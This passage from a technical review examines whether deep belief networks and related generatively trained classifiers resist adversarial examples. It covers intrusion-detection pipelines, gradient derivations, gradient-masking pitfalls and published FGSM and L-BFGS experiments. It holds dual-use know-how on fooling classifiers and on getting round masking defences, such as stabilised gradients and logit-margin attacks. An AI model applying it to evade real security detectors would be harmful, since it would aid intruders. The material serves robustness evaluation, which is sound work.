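where W^k and c^k are the weights and hidden biases of the k-th RBM. A new softmax layer turns the top features into class probabilities. Backpropagation then adjusts all the weights to minimise −log p_y on labelled examples.

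An unrolled DBN has the same form as an MLP, so copying its weights into an ordinary sigmoid MLP of the same size would give the same outputs and gradients for every input, and the same adversarial examples. If an unrolled DBN is harder to fool than an ordinary MLP, the reason must therefore be the values of its weights, not its architecture.

Fine-tuning also makes the weights W^k unreliable as a model of the inputs. It changes them to improve the class probabilities, and nothing in its objective keeps the free energy low for real inputs and high for others. A designer who wants to use the free energy to check whether an input is plausible therefore has to keep a copy of the RBMs from before fine-tuning.

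### What pre-training changes in the weights

Two MLPs of the same shape can differ greatly depending on their initial weights. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) studied this by training networks with one to five hidden layers on digits and simple shapes, with and without pre-training. They repeated the digit experiments with up to 400 random starting points. They pre-trained with either RBMs or denoising auto-encoders, which learn to restore inputs after random corruption. The two methods gave qualitatively similar results, though some of the published figures come from only one of them.

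With pre-training, the error on MNIST fell steadily as the network grew from one hidden layer to four. Without it, the error rose after two layers, and networks with five layers failed to train. Results also varied much more between random starting points without pre-training. Erhan and colleagues write that pre-training "adds robustness", but they mean this lower sensitivity to the starting point and did not test adversarial examples.

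In one experiment with denoising auto-encoders, most of the benefit of pre-training came from how the weights fit together, and little came from their size alone. The experiment replaced each layer's pre-trained weights with random weights drawn from the same distribution of values, then fine-tuned the network. With two hidden layers, this gave an average error of 1.69%, compared with 1.77% for the usual random start and 1.37% for real pre-training.

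Pre-training seems to act as a regulariser rather than help backpropagation fit the training data. In networks with two or three hidden layers, it did not reliably lower the training loss, but at the same training loss, the pre-trained networks had a lower loss on test images. Pre-training also helped networks with large layers and harmed networks with small ones, which again suggests regularisation. A small layer can represent only the strongest patterns in the images, and these may carry little information about the class.

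Ordinary regularisers matter less as the amount of data grows, but the regularising effect of pre-training persisted. When Erhan and colleagues trained networks on 10 million digits, made by randomly distorting MNIST images, the pre-trained networks still performed better than the others. This result is less certain than those on MNIST because they used only one random starting point for each model. Their explanation is that early training examples move the weights into a region that later training rarely leaves, and pre-training determines which region that is.

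Pictures of the learned features support this account. In a DBN trained on the distorted digits, the first-layer features looked almost the same before and after 7.5 million fine-tuning updates, while the third layer changed more. So an unrolled DBN can keep much of what it learned without labels, and it could in principle be more or less vulnerable than an MLP trained from random weights. Erhan and colleagues also report that pre-training makes the weights larger, which makes a sigmoid network more nonlinear. Larger weights can amplify small changes to the input.

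### Frozen features and a separate classifier

Designers can also keep the pre-trained weights fixed and feed the top-layer features to another classifier, such as a support vector machine or an MLP. Alhajim's 2025 intrusion detector combines a DBN and an MLP in this way. Supervised training is quick because the labels affect only the added classifier.

No label influences the features in this approach, so they may not suit the task, as Larochelle and Bengio warn. Choosing the number of hidden units or the learning rate is also awkward, because one can see how each choice affects accuracy only after training the second classifier.

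Frozen features have an advantage over fine-tuned ones for studying vulnerability, because their weights come entirely from modelling the inputs. An attack on the combined system therefore tests those features directly. The classifier on top can still be the weak point, since it may rely on features that change easily.

### From raw traffic to a decision

An intrusion detector needs several steps before a DBN can process any traffic. Belarbi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *An Intrusion Detection System based on Deep Belief Networks*, describe them for CICIDS2017, a dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. Its makers simulated the normal traffic of 25 users over five days and launched common attacks on the same network. The detector works like this:

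1. **Extract features.** A traffic analyser turns the raw packets into records with 78 features each. Belarbi and colleagues leave out the contents of packets, the addresses and the port numbers.
2. **Remove redundant features and merge classes.** They drop ten features that never vary and 17 that correlate strongly with others. They also merge similar attacks into five classes and remove one attack type that has too few records.
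3. **Split the data.** Training gets 60% of the records, and validation and testing get 20% each, with every class in the same proportion in all three parts.
4. **Scale the features.** A quantile transformation replaces each value by its rank among the records, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, so a few extreme values cannot distort the scale.
5. **Compress the features.** Principal component analysis combines correlated features into fewer new ones. The paper states that 25 components keep 99% of the variance, but both of its networks have 49 inputs, so it is unclear whether the final models used this step.
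6. **Balance the classes.** The best results came from randomly removing benign training records and adding artificial attack records with SMOTE, a method that creates new examples between existing ones of the same class.
7. **Pre-train.** Five RBMs with 128, 256, 128, 128 and 64 hidden units learn one after another from the training records, without labels.
8. **Fine-tune.** A softmax layer with six units goes on top, and backpropagation adjusts all the weights for 30 passes through the data.
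9. **Decide.** The detector assigns each new record to the class with the highest probability and raises an alarm for any class except benign.

The scaling step changes how a perturbation budget relates to actual traffic. After a quantile transformation, a change of 0.1 moves a feature past a tenth of all records, which may take a few bytes where records are dense and several megabytes where they are sparse. A small change to the network's input may therefore require a large change to the traffic, or vice versa.

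Malware detectors follow a similar sequence but start from programs. Static analysis examines a program's code without running it, while dynamic analysis records what the program does when it runs. *DroidDetector* (Yuan, Lu and Xue, 2016) combines features from both to detect malicious Android apps. The detector in *Deep Neural Networks for Automatic Android Malware Detection* uses a DBN with static features. It extracts an app's API calls, which are requests to operating system functions, and groups calls from the same part of the code into blocks. On real samples from a security company, blocks worked better than separate calls, and the DBN worked better than stacked auto-encoders. This ranking is for recognising new malware and may not hold for malware altered to deceive the detectors.

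### Why accuracy misleads

About 82.3% of Belarbi and colleagues' test records are benign, so a program that labels everything benign would be 82.3% accurate without detecting a single attack. Even very high accuracy can hide a serious failure. The DBN classified 99.84% of the test records correctly, but the two rarest attack classes together make up only 799 of the 439,595 records. If the DBN had missed all 799, its accuracy would still have been 99.66%.

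Recall and precision expose such failures. The recall for a class is the share of its records that the detector finds, and the precision is the share of its alarms for that class that are correct. The F1 score combines them as 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and it is low if either is low. Belarbi and colleagues compared their DBN with an MLP on the same records:

| Class | Test records | MLP recall | DBN recall | MLP precision | DBN precision |
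|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 361,854 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Denial of service | 63,847 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Port scan | 11,401 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Brute force | 1,694 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Web attack | 412 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 48.8% | 82.9% |
| Botnet | 387 | 98.4% | 99.2% | 43.1% | 51.5% |

The DBN and the MLP perform nearly equally on the common classes and differ mainly in precision on the rare ones. The MLP labelled 407 benign records as web attacks, while the DBN mislabelled only 60 this way. In total, the DBN raised 504 false alarms and the MLP 1,044. However, the DBN missed slightly more attacks, misclassifying 136 attack records as benign, compared with 128 for the MLP.

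Belarbi and colleagues report average F1 scores of 0.940 for the DBN and 0.873 for the MLP. Averaging the six F1 scores calculated from their published counts gives the same figure for the MLP but 0.927 for the DBN, so the real gap may be slightly smaller. They also list two detectors with higher F1 scores, 0.982 and 0.996, but those only separate attacks from benign traffic, which is easier than telling five kinds of attack apart.

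They suggest that the two-stage training may explain the DBN's better precision. The experiment can't show this, because the two networks differ in much more than pre-training. The DBN has five hidden layers and about 97,000 weights, while the MLP has two hidden layers and about 7,600. The networks were also trained with different optimisers, and the DBN had 30 passes of labelled training while the MLP had ten. A fair test would train the same five-layer network from random weights, with the same optimiser and number of passes.

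Precision also depends on how common attacks are. They make up almost 18% of these records but may be far rarer on a real network. If one record in 10,000 were an attack and the DBN made errors at the same rates as in the test, it would catch nearly all of the 100 attacks in a million records and raise about 1,390 false alarms. About 93% of its alarms would then be false. Belarbi and colleagues accept some false alarms because missing an attack is worse, but an operator who gets this many may start to ignore all alarms.

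Many studies of intrusion detection still rely on accuracy. The survey *Shallow and Deep Networks Intrusion Detection System* (2017) describes a DBN whose designers recommended it because of its 97.5% accuracy. Belarbi and colleagues criticise the DBN study for omitting precision and recall. Alhajim's accuracy figures have the same limitation.

### How to recognise a genuine DBN

Some papers call a network with several hidden layers a DBN but never report an RBM stage. If the network was trained without one, it is an ordinary MLP, and attacks on it provide no evidence about generative pre-training.

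Readers can check this by looking for three settings:

- the learning rate of the RBMs
- the number of epochs, or passes through the data, for which each RBM trained
- the number of contrastive divergence steps, which papers also call Gibbs steps

An MLP trained only by backpropagation doesn't use these settings, so if a paper states them, its model almost certainly had an RBM stage. Belarbi and colleagues give them as a learning rate of 0.1, ten epochs and one step. A paper may omit the settings even though its authors trained RBMs, and published code can sometimes show whether they did. A learning rate or number of epochs with no mention of RBMs isn't enough evidence, because fine-tuning has those settings too.

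A network can pass this test even if its RBMs had little effect on the final weights. If pre-training was very short or fine-tuning used a high learning rate, those weights may be close to what backpropagation would have found from a random start. Erhan and colleagues saw stable features in networks trained on digits, but other data and settings may give different results. The best evidence of the RBMs' effect is a comparison with a second network of the same shape that had the same labelled training but skipped the RBM stage. Without this control, any difference between a DBN and an MLP under attack could come from depth, layer size or the type of unit.

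## What the mathematics predicts about small input changes

A fine-tuned DBN turns inputs into class probabilities with the same formula as a sigmoid MLP, so the same calculation gives the effect of a small input change in both networks. The effect depends on the weights and on how close each unit is to saturation. This calculation also explains how a gradient attack can fail even on a network that is easy to fool.

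### The input gradient of a fine-tuned DBN

As before, let h^k be the activities of layer k and W^k the weights that lead into it, with h⁰ = x for the input. Let L be the number of hidden layers. The scores that enter the softmax, called logits, are z = d + h^L U, where U and d are the weights and biases of the output units. The attacker wants to lower the margin, which is the logit of the correct class y minus the logit of a rival class k:

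m(x) = z_y − z_k.

The network prefers y to k while m is positive. With only two classes, p_y = σ(m).

A sigmoid unit with activity h has a slope of h(1 − h). A small change in unit i of one layer therefore changes unit j of the next by h_j(1 − h_j)W_ij times as much. Applying the chain rule through all the layers gives

∇ₓm = W¹D¹ W²D² … W^L D^L (u_y − u_k),

where D^k is a diagonal matrix of the slopes in layer k, and u_y is the column of U that belongs to class y.

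Since the slope of a sigmoid unit never exceeds 1/4, three hidden layers multiply a change by at most 1/64 along any one path, before counting the weights. If all three units on the path have an activity of 0.99, the factor is about one millionth. Large weights can offset this, since a weight of 4 cancels a slope of 1/4. The number of paths can too, since three layers of 500 units give 125 million paths from each pixel to each output.

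The usual loss, J = −log p_y, adds one more factor to this gradient. With two classes,

∇ₓJ = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓm.

For FGSM, a tiny gradient serves as well as a large one, provided the computer doesn't round it to zero.

### Free energy is differentiable too

Choosing the label with the lowest free energy also gives the attacker a gradient. Write a_j = c_j + (vᵀW)_j for the input that hidden unit j of the top RBM receives from the features v. The margin between two labels is then

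F(v, k) − F(v, y) = d_y − d_k + Σ_j [log(1 + e^(a_j + U_jy)) − log(1 + e^(a_j + U_jk))].

The derivative of log(1 + e^a) is σ(a), so the slope with respect to feature i is

Σ_j W_ij [σ(a_j + U_jy) − σ(a_j + U_jk)].

The bracket is the difference between the probabilities that hidden unit j is on under the two labels. To get from the features to the pixels, the attacker multiplies by the lower layers' matrices, W¹D¹, W²D² and so on, as before.

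The small RBM from the earlier examples shows how well the gradient predicts the effect of a small input change. For the input (1, 1), the margin between classes A and B is 2.74. The hidden unit is on with probability 0.95 under A and 0.27 under B, so the margin's slope with respect to each visible unit is 2 × 0.68 = 1.37. Lowering both inputs by 0.25 should therefore cut the margin by 0.68, to about 2.05. The exact margin is 2.00, and the probability of A falls from 0.94 to 0.88.

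Classifying with a generative model therefore doesn't block a gradient attack. To test whether generative training protects a classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues chose a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a relative of the DBN, because its inference procedure is differentiable and the model needs no separate classifier on top.

Rejecting inputs whose free energy F(v) exceeds a threshold would restrict the attacker, who would then need an altered input that still has a high probability under the model. But F(v) is differentiable, like the margin, so the attacker can lower the margin and keep F(v) below the threshold in the same search.

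Classifiers that depend on distance behave differently under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near a learned point. FGSM with ε = 0.25 made it misclassify 55.4% of digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was just 1.2%. A free-energy classifier with Gaussian visible units does not get this benefit, even though its free energy contains the squared distance from the input to the biases. In a single RBM, all labels share the squared term, so it cancels. With one RBM per class and features scaled to unit variance, the difference between two squared terms is a linear function of v.

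### Twenty features and a budget of 0.1

Suppose a detector with two classes has 20 features, and the margin has a slope of +1.5 or −1.5 on each of them. The attacker may change every feature by ε = 0.1. If each change goes in the harmful direction, the margin falls by

20 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 3.0.

An input with a margin of 2.5, for which the detector assigns probability 0.92 to the correct class, ends up with a margin of −0.5. That probability falls to 0.38, so the detector misclassifies the input.

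Random signs have far less effect, averaging zero with a standard deviation of √20 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.67. This decision flips only if at least 19 of the 20 signs point in the harmful direction, which happens about once in 50,000 tries.

The shift from random noise grows only with the square root of the number of features, so the gap between the effects of attack and noise widens as features are added. With 784 pixels, a slope of 0.038 per pixel gives the same aligned shift of 3.0, while random signs shift the margin by about 0.11. Passing a test with random noise is therefore weak evidence that a network resists attack.

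The smallest budget that flips the decision is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute slopes, here 2.5 / 30 = 0.083. Doubling all the output weights would double the margin and raise the probability to 0.99, but it would also double the slopes, so the smallest budget would still be 0.083. High confidence therefore doesn't show that an input is far from the decision boundary.

The analysis above assumes that the margin is linear within the budget, but real networks can deviate from that. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption on networks whose output is exactly linear within each of many small regions. Inputs and their FGSM versions typically lay in different regions, and the output was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The paper takes this to refute the linear explanation of adversarial examples. FGSM still fools such networks,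 so the finding does not make them safe. But it means the figure of 3.0 is an estimate, and an attacker should recompute the gradient at each step, as PGD does.

### Would pre-trained weights help?

One argument for DBNs is that features learned from the inputs may be smoother. Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, measured the sensitivity of a layer by the sum of all its squared derivatives with respect to the input. For sigmoid units this sum is

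Σ_j [h_j(1 − h_j)]² Σ_i W_ij²,

so it is small when the weights are small or the units are saturated. They reasoned that good features should hardly move under a tiny change to a likely input, and added the sum as a penalty when training auto-encoders. An RBM's features have the same form, but contrastive divergence includes no such penalty. Any smoothness is a side effect, and Erhan and colleagues' finding that pre-training enlarges the weights points the other way. Even with the penalty, training flattens the features only in the immediate neighbourhood of the training inputs. A budget of 0.25 on every pixel reaches well beyond that, and fine-tuning can undo the effect.

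A second argument, that RBM weights follow the data, also applies to MLPs. Contrastive divergence builds an RBM's weights from products of pixels and hidden activities, and backpropagation changes each first-layer weight in an MLP in proportion to its input pixel. The two methods differ for a pixel that is black in every training image. Without weight decay, backpropagation leaves that pixel's weights at their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit. Contrastive divergence lowers the weights, but only until the pixel's reconstruction is nearly black, and the pixel's bias can achieve that by itself. Pre-training may therefore help a little here, but it doesn't remove the problem.

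Weights that follow the data can also be easy to exploit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Its worst-case perturbation at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%, although people could not readily see how the pattern related to 3s or 7s.

*Defence against adversarial attacks using classical and quantum-enhanced Boltzmann machines* (2020) reports that Boltzmann machines used as classifiers are much more robust than standard deep networks, and attributes the difference to overfitting by discriminative models. Overfitting may contribute to vulnerability, but it can't be necessary, because the logistic regression is vulnerable even though it is a simple model that fits its task well. The claim also concerns classifiers that keep their generative model, which most fine-tuned DBNs don't.

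The best argument against expecting any protection is that fine-tuning minimises −log p_y only at the training inputs, so the loss doesn't depend on the network's output a distance ε away. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with enough hidden units, unlike a linear classifier, can represent a function that stays constant around each training input and still separates the classes. Ordinary training doesn't require the network to learn such a function. Pre-training changes where fine-tuning starts, so it might lead to a more robust network by chance, but the loss gives no reason to expect that.

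### Saturated units hide adversarial examples

Saturation looks like a more direct route to robustness, because a small input change has almost no effect when nearly all hidden units are at 0 or 1. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained networks to saturate. They report better accuracy under FGSM than adversarial training gives, and relative robustness to many-step attacks. This matters for DBNs because their units may saturate without being explicitly trained to. According to figures in *Improving Deep Learning through Automatic Programming* (2018), an average of 78.59% of an RBM's hidden units were saturated for each input before fine-tuning.

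A classifier can have a gradient near zero at an input and still have an adversarial example nearby. Suppose someone multiplies all the weights and biases of the first layer by 100. Almost every unit in that layer is then very close to 0 or 1, and the gradient nearly disappears. But each unit still switches at exactly the same inputs as before. An input change that pushed many units past their switching points still does so, and it now moves each of them nearly the full distance between 0 and 1.

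In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained three-layer sigmoid MLPs with and without a penalty that pushes the hidden units into saturation, then attacked both with FGSM.

| Sigmoid MLP | No attack | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with a stabilised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 98% | 2.5% | not needed |
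| With the penalty | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |

In the saturated network, more than 98% of the gradient components were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images, every component was zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged and the network classified them as before.

Brendel and Bethge recovered a usable gradient by making the sigmoids less steep while computing it, then tried the resulting image on the original network. For a unit whose summed input is 20, the true slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but 32-bit arithmetic stores the activity h as exactly 1 and the slope h(1 − h) as 0. Dividing the sum by ten gives an activity of 0.88 and a slope of 0.105, which is large enough for the attacker to work out how to change the input. Brendel and Bethge do not claim that the same attack would break Nayebi and Ganguli's networks, because they had no access to the code. Still, their result is the closest test of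 the saturation argument for a fine-tuned DBN, which is also a sigmoid MLP.

The softmax can cause the same failure even when no hidden unit is saturated, because the loss gradient contains the factor 1 − p_y. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this in networks that recognise marked bubbles on ballots. One image had logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The second class's probability was too small for the computer to store, and the first class's came out as exactly 1, so the loss gradient was zero.

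They avoided this problem by attacking the difference between the logits, which doesn't pass through the softmax. At ε = 16/255, the CNN ResNet-20 had 64.7% accuracy under an attack on the usual loss and 0% under the same attack on the logits. None of their networks had a defence, so an ordinary DBN with very confident outputs could look robust for the same reason.

### Random binary units

A DBN that samples binary hidden states while classifying is harder to attack with naive methods. A sampled unit jumps between 0 and 1, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The output also varies from run to run, so a gradient computed on one run may be inaccurate for the next.

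Athalye and colleagues handle the jumps by running the network unchanged but computing the gradient as if the layer were a smooth function, which for a sampled unit would be its sigmoid. They handle the randomness by averaging the gradient over many runs, which is valid because the gradient of an average output is the average of the gradients.

They attacked a defence called stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units in every layer. Its inventors had tested it only with single-step attacks. Averaging gradients over ten runs reduced the defended network's accuracy on small colour photographs to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to 0% at ε = 0.031. Even when an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs, accuracy at ε = 0.031 was below 10%.

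A DBN that chooses its label by Gibbs sampling is even easier for an attacker to handle, because the attacker can differentiate the free energies and ignore the sampling. For fixed features, a long run of sampling produces labels with the same probabilities that the free energies give directly.

Some zero gradients do reflect real protection. If a program rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification, a change of less than 0.25 has no effect on a pixel that starts within 0.25 of black or white, as most MNIST pixels do. But any classifier can use such rounding, so a test that includes it should apply it to both the DBN and the MLP.

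### How to test for masking

Athalye and colleagues list another symptom that is easy to check: an attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs. Such an attack should succeed on every input, because the attacker can replace the whole image. ResNet-20 failed this check on the ballots, keeping 64.4% accuracy under the attack on the usual loss even when every pixel could take any value.

The other symptom is that random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. In the example with 20 features, about two of 100,000 random sign patterns would flip the decision. Random search is therefore a useful check for detectors with few features, but with 784 pixels it would almost never find one.

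Current practice combines attacks that fail for different reasons. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a popular set of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using the usual loss and the other a ratio of logit differences. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), many models that had seemed reliable did much worse under this kind of testing.

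The logit ratio needs at least three classes, so it doesn't work for a detector that only separates attacks from normal traffic. Mahmood and colleagues solved this by dropping the denominator and keeping only the difference in the numerator.

Standard software needs checking too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. The self-adjusting version of PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, on the same dataset. The paper favours plotting accuracy over a range of perturbation limits (ε), since results at a single limit can make a model or an attack look better than it is.

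Researchers can also screen for masking before the main test. The preprint *Auto-ART* (2026) combines three warning signals, including the gap between white-box and black-box results, and finds that they work better together than any one does alone.

A sound evaluation of a DBN would report how often the gradient is exactly zero, attack the logits as well as the loss, average over runs if any units are random, and include an attack that does not use gradients. An input should count as robust only if it survives every attack.

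### A limit that applies to every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, start from assumptions about the data instead of the network. They assume that a generative model g produces every input as x = g(z), where z is a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. They also assume that g is smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving z by some distance moves x by at most L times that distance.

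Now take any classifier that assigns no more than half of the inputs to any one class. Let r(x) be the size of the smallest change that alters its decision on x. Then

P(r(x) ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L, the right-hand side is 0.83. So for any classifier, at least 83% of inputs each have some change of size 2L or less that alters the decision. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as z, a typical image has a length of about √d. With d = 100 and L = 1, a change of size 2L is about one fifth as long as a typical image.

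The proof uses the fact that, for a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions, at least 95% of the probability lies within a distance of 2 of any boundary that divides the space into two halves of equal probability. A typical z is about √d from the origin, so almost every point is comparatively close to the boundary. Because g is smooth, nearby values of z produce similar images, so almost every image is also close to the boundary. The most robust classifiers have boundaries that are flat in the space of z, even if they are strongly curved in the space of pixels.

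The altered images in this argument are outputs of g. An attacker who can also use images outside that set will do at least as well, but a defender can limit the advantage. Fawzi and colleagues show that a classifier which first replaces each input with the nearest output of g is at least half as robust to arbitrary changes as to changes within the set. A DBN's upward pass has no comparable step. The replacement can't protect against adversarial examples that g generates. Athalye and colleagues found such examples for Defense-GAN, a defence that projects digits onto the outputs of a generative model, although their attack on the complete system succeeded only 45% of the time.

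The theorem still holds approximately if g only comes close to the true data distribution. To compare the limit with real classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with d = 100 on two sets of colour images, SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). The table shows how large a change, as a fraction of the average image length, is enough to fool the classifier on a quarter of the images.

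| Dataset | Classifier | Theoretical limit | Measured, outputs of g only | Measured, any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Two-layer LeNet | 0.36 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0002 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The limit doesn't show whether a DBN is more robust than an MLP or a CNN, because it depends only on g and on how the classifier divides the inputs among the classes. The generative model in the theorem describes where the data come from, so learning its own generative model doesn't by itself raise a classifier's limit. Two classifiers can also differ greatly in robustness while both stay below the limit. On CIFAR-10, a network with adversarial training was ten times as robust to arbitrary changes as the same kind of network without it, but still 50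 times less robust than the limit allows.

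## Gradient attacks on generatively trained networks

The mathematics gives little reason to expect that generative training protects a classifier. Only a few experiments have tested this with gradient attacks, and they used models related to the standard DBN: a deep Boltzmann machine, classifiers built on autoencoder features, networks with random binary units, and a small RBM. These experiments date from 2013 to 2020, and attacks have improved since. The successful attacks still show vulnerability, because the adversarial examples exist whatever method found them, but a newer attack might succeed where an older one failed.

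### A deep Boltzmann machine under FGSM

A deep Boltzmann machine (DBM), as the review *Deep Learning for Computer Vision* explains, has layers like those of a DBN, but its connections run in both directions between all layers, not only the top two. Each hidden layer of a DBM therefore takes input from the layer above as well as the layer below. With two hidden layers and label units at the top, a DBM classifies an image v by repeating three updates:

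h¹ ← σ(c¹ + vW¹ + h²(W²)ᵀ)

h² ← σ(c² + h¹W² + yUᵀ)

y ← softmax(d + h²U).

Here y holds the class probabilities, and U contains the weights between the top hidden layer and the label units. This procedure is mean-field inference, which passes on each unit's probability instead of a random 0 or 1. Every step is smooth, so backpropagation can compute the gradient of the final label probabilities with respect to the pixels.

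Multi-prediction training prepares all the layers for this procedure at once. In *Joint Training Deep Boltzmann Machines for Classification* (2013), the algorithm chooses at random, with equal probability, whether the network receives each variable in a training example or has to predict it. The network then runs five to ten rounds of mean-field inference, and backpropagation through all the rounds reduces the prediction error. The same network learns both to fill in missing pixels and to classify the digit.

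Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a DBM trained this way. They were testing the idea that generative training constrains a network more tightly, or teaches it to be confident only about real data. The DBM misclassified 0.88% of unaltered MNIST digits and 97.5% after one FGSM step with ε = 0.25. The table compares this error rate with those of the other models they attacked at the same ε.

| Model | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
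|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier on pixels | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Deep Boltzmann machine | 97.5% | not reported |
| Average of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% | not reported |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Radial basis function network | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Maxout network with adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The DBM's robust accuracy at this budget is at most 2.5%. Gradient masking isn't a concern, since the attack found adversarial examples almost every time by following the gradients.

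The table is much less useful for ranking the models. A perturbation of ε = 0.25 is so large that every undefended network except the radial basis function network misclassifies about 90% or more of the digits. The DBM could be more robust than the maxout network at ε = 0.05 without this being visible in these figures. The missing confidence figure also leaves part of the original idea untested. The DBM may have been unsure about the altered digits, as the radial basis function network was, or it may have assigned them a low probability as images.

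### What carries over to a DBN

The result applies most directly to a DBN with label units, because both networks use a generative model to choose the label. It also weakens two arguments for expecting a DBN to resist attack.

A single gradient step fooled the DBM even though its lower layers get feedback from the higher ones. This is evidence against the argument that deep belief networks are vulnerable because their quick upward pass lacks such feedback. Feedback can also spread an error, because once the top layer favours the wrong digit, it pushes the lower layers towards features of that digit.

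Multi-prediction training hides about half the variables in each example, but it gave the DBM no useful protection against adversarial attacks. This counts against the other argument, that a network that can handle missing pixels should also handle altered ones. An attacker chooses the changes that do the most damage, and randomly hidden pixels rarely resemble them.

The comparison is weakest in how the weights were trained. A DBN learns its weights one layer at a time by contrastive divergence, while this DBM learned them by backpropagation, which also trained it to predict labels. A proponent of generative training could object that the DBM was partly a discriminative classifier. A DBN trained purely as a generative model might therefore still resist the attacks, and Goodfellow and colleagues accept that some other form of generative training might confer resistance. The objection doesn't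 apply to a fine-tuned DBN, because the final stage of its training uses backpropagation and aims only to predict labels.

### Classifying from autoencoder features

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a layer of hidden features. Like an RBM, it needs no labels, so a classifier on top of frozen autoencoder features resembles a DBN without fine-tuning. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013), which introduced adversarial examples for deep networks, included such a classifier, with 400 sigmoid features and a softmax layer.

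Their attack looks for the smallest change r that makes the network assign a chosen wrong label l to an image x. It minimises

c·‖r‖ + J(x + r, l)

while keeping all pixels between 0 and 1, and it searches for a suitable value of c. The optimiser, L-BFGS, takes many gradient-guided steps. Since this attack has no budget ε, a network's score is the average distortion needed to bring its accuracy down to 0%. Distortion here means the root-mean-square change per pixel, √(Σ(x′_i − x_i)² / n).

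| Network | Clean test error | Distortion at 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax on pixels, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Softmax on pixels, stronger weight decay | 9.4% | 0.100 |
| Sigmoid MLP, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Sigmoid MLP, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Softmax on 400 frozen autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The attack needed 32% to 48% more distortion to fool the autoencoder network than to fool the two MLPs. This is the best evidence from these early experiments that features learned without labels can help a network resist attack. But the gain is small in absolute terms, from about 15 or 17 grey levels per pixel to 22, on a scale of 255.

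The cause of the gain is unclear because the networks also differ in depth and width, and the autoencoder was trained to keep most of its features inactive. In the softmax classifiers, stronger weight decay alone raised the distortion from 0.062 to 0.100, above the autoencoder network's figure, without any unsupervised learning. A fair control would start a 400-unit sigmoid layer from random weights and train it with labels. The optimiser may also have missed smaller adversarial changes, especially if many autoencoder features were saturated.

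Szegedy and colleagues also tested how well the altered images transfer between networks. Images made against the two MLPs fooled the autoencoder network only 2.0% and 2.7% of the time. Between the MLPs, the rates were 6.6% and 20.3%, depending on the direction. Images made against the autoencoder network fooled the smaller MLP 9.4% of the time and the larger one 6.6%.

Transferred examples can still fool the autoencoder network, despite these low rates. The attack stops at the smallest change that fools its target network, so the resulting example lies just across that network's decision boundary. In a separate test that did not include the autoencoder network, enlarging such changes to a distortion of 0.1 raised the transfer rate between two sigmoid networks from 26.2% to 98%. The rate for a third network, trained on different images, rose from 5.9% to 43%. Examples made against a heavily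 regularised softmax classifier, with a distortion of 0.14, fooled the autoencoder network 34.4% of the time and the two MLPs 48.1% and 47% of the time.

Szegedy and colleagues call the autoencoder network the most resilient of the group but "not fully immune". They also attacked a much larger network, with about a billion parameters, trained without labels on about 10 million YouTube images. They trained a car detector on its top-layer features without fine-tuning the network. Changes to the images that were hard to see made the detector miss cars it had recognised before.

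### An autoencoder in front of the classifier

A generative model could also remove adversarial changes from an image before classification. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, trained an autoencoder with three hidden layers to restore adversarial digits to the originals and leave unaltered digits unchanged. They placed it in front of two MLPs, a CNN and a classifier built on 400 autoencoder features.

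At first the autoencoder worked very well, cutting each network's error under attack from nearly 100% to between 2.2% and 9.2%. It also worked on examples made against networks not used in its training. When trained only on attacks against the smaller MLP, it cut the CNN's error to 7.7%. A denoising autoencoder trained only on random noise reduced the errors to between 4.9% and 11.5% at its better noise setting.

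But these adversarial examples were made against the classifiers alone. An autoencoder and a classifier together form a longer feed-forward network, and an attacker who knows about both parts can compute the gradient through the whole network. Gu and Rigazio also ran this attack, using a faster version of Szegedy and colleagues' method with one value of c for all images. The table shows the average distortion the attack needed, with a third column for a defence described below.

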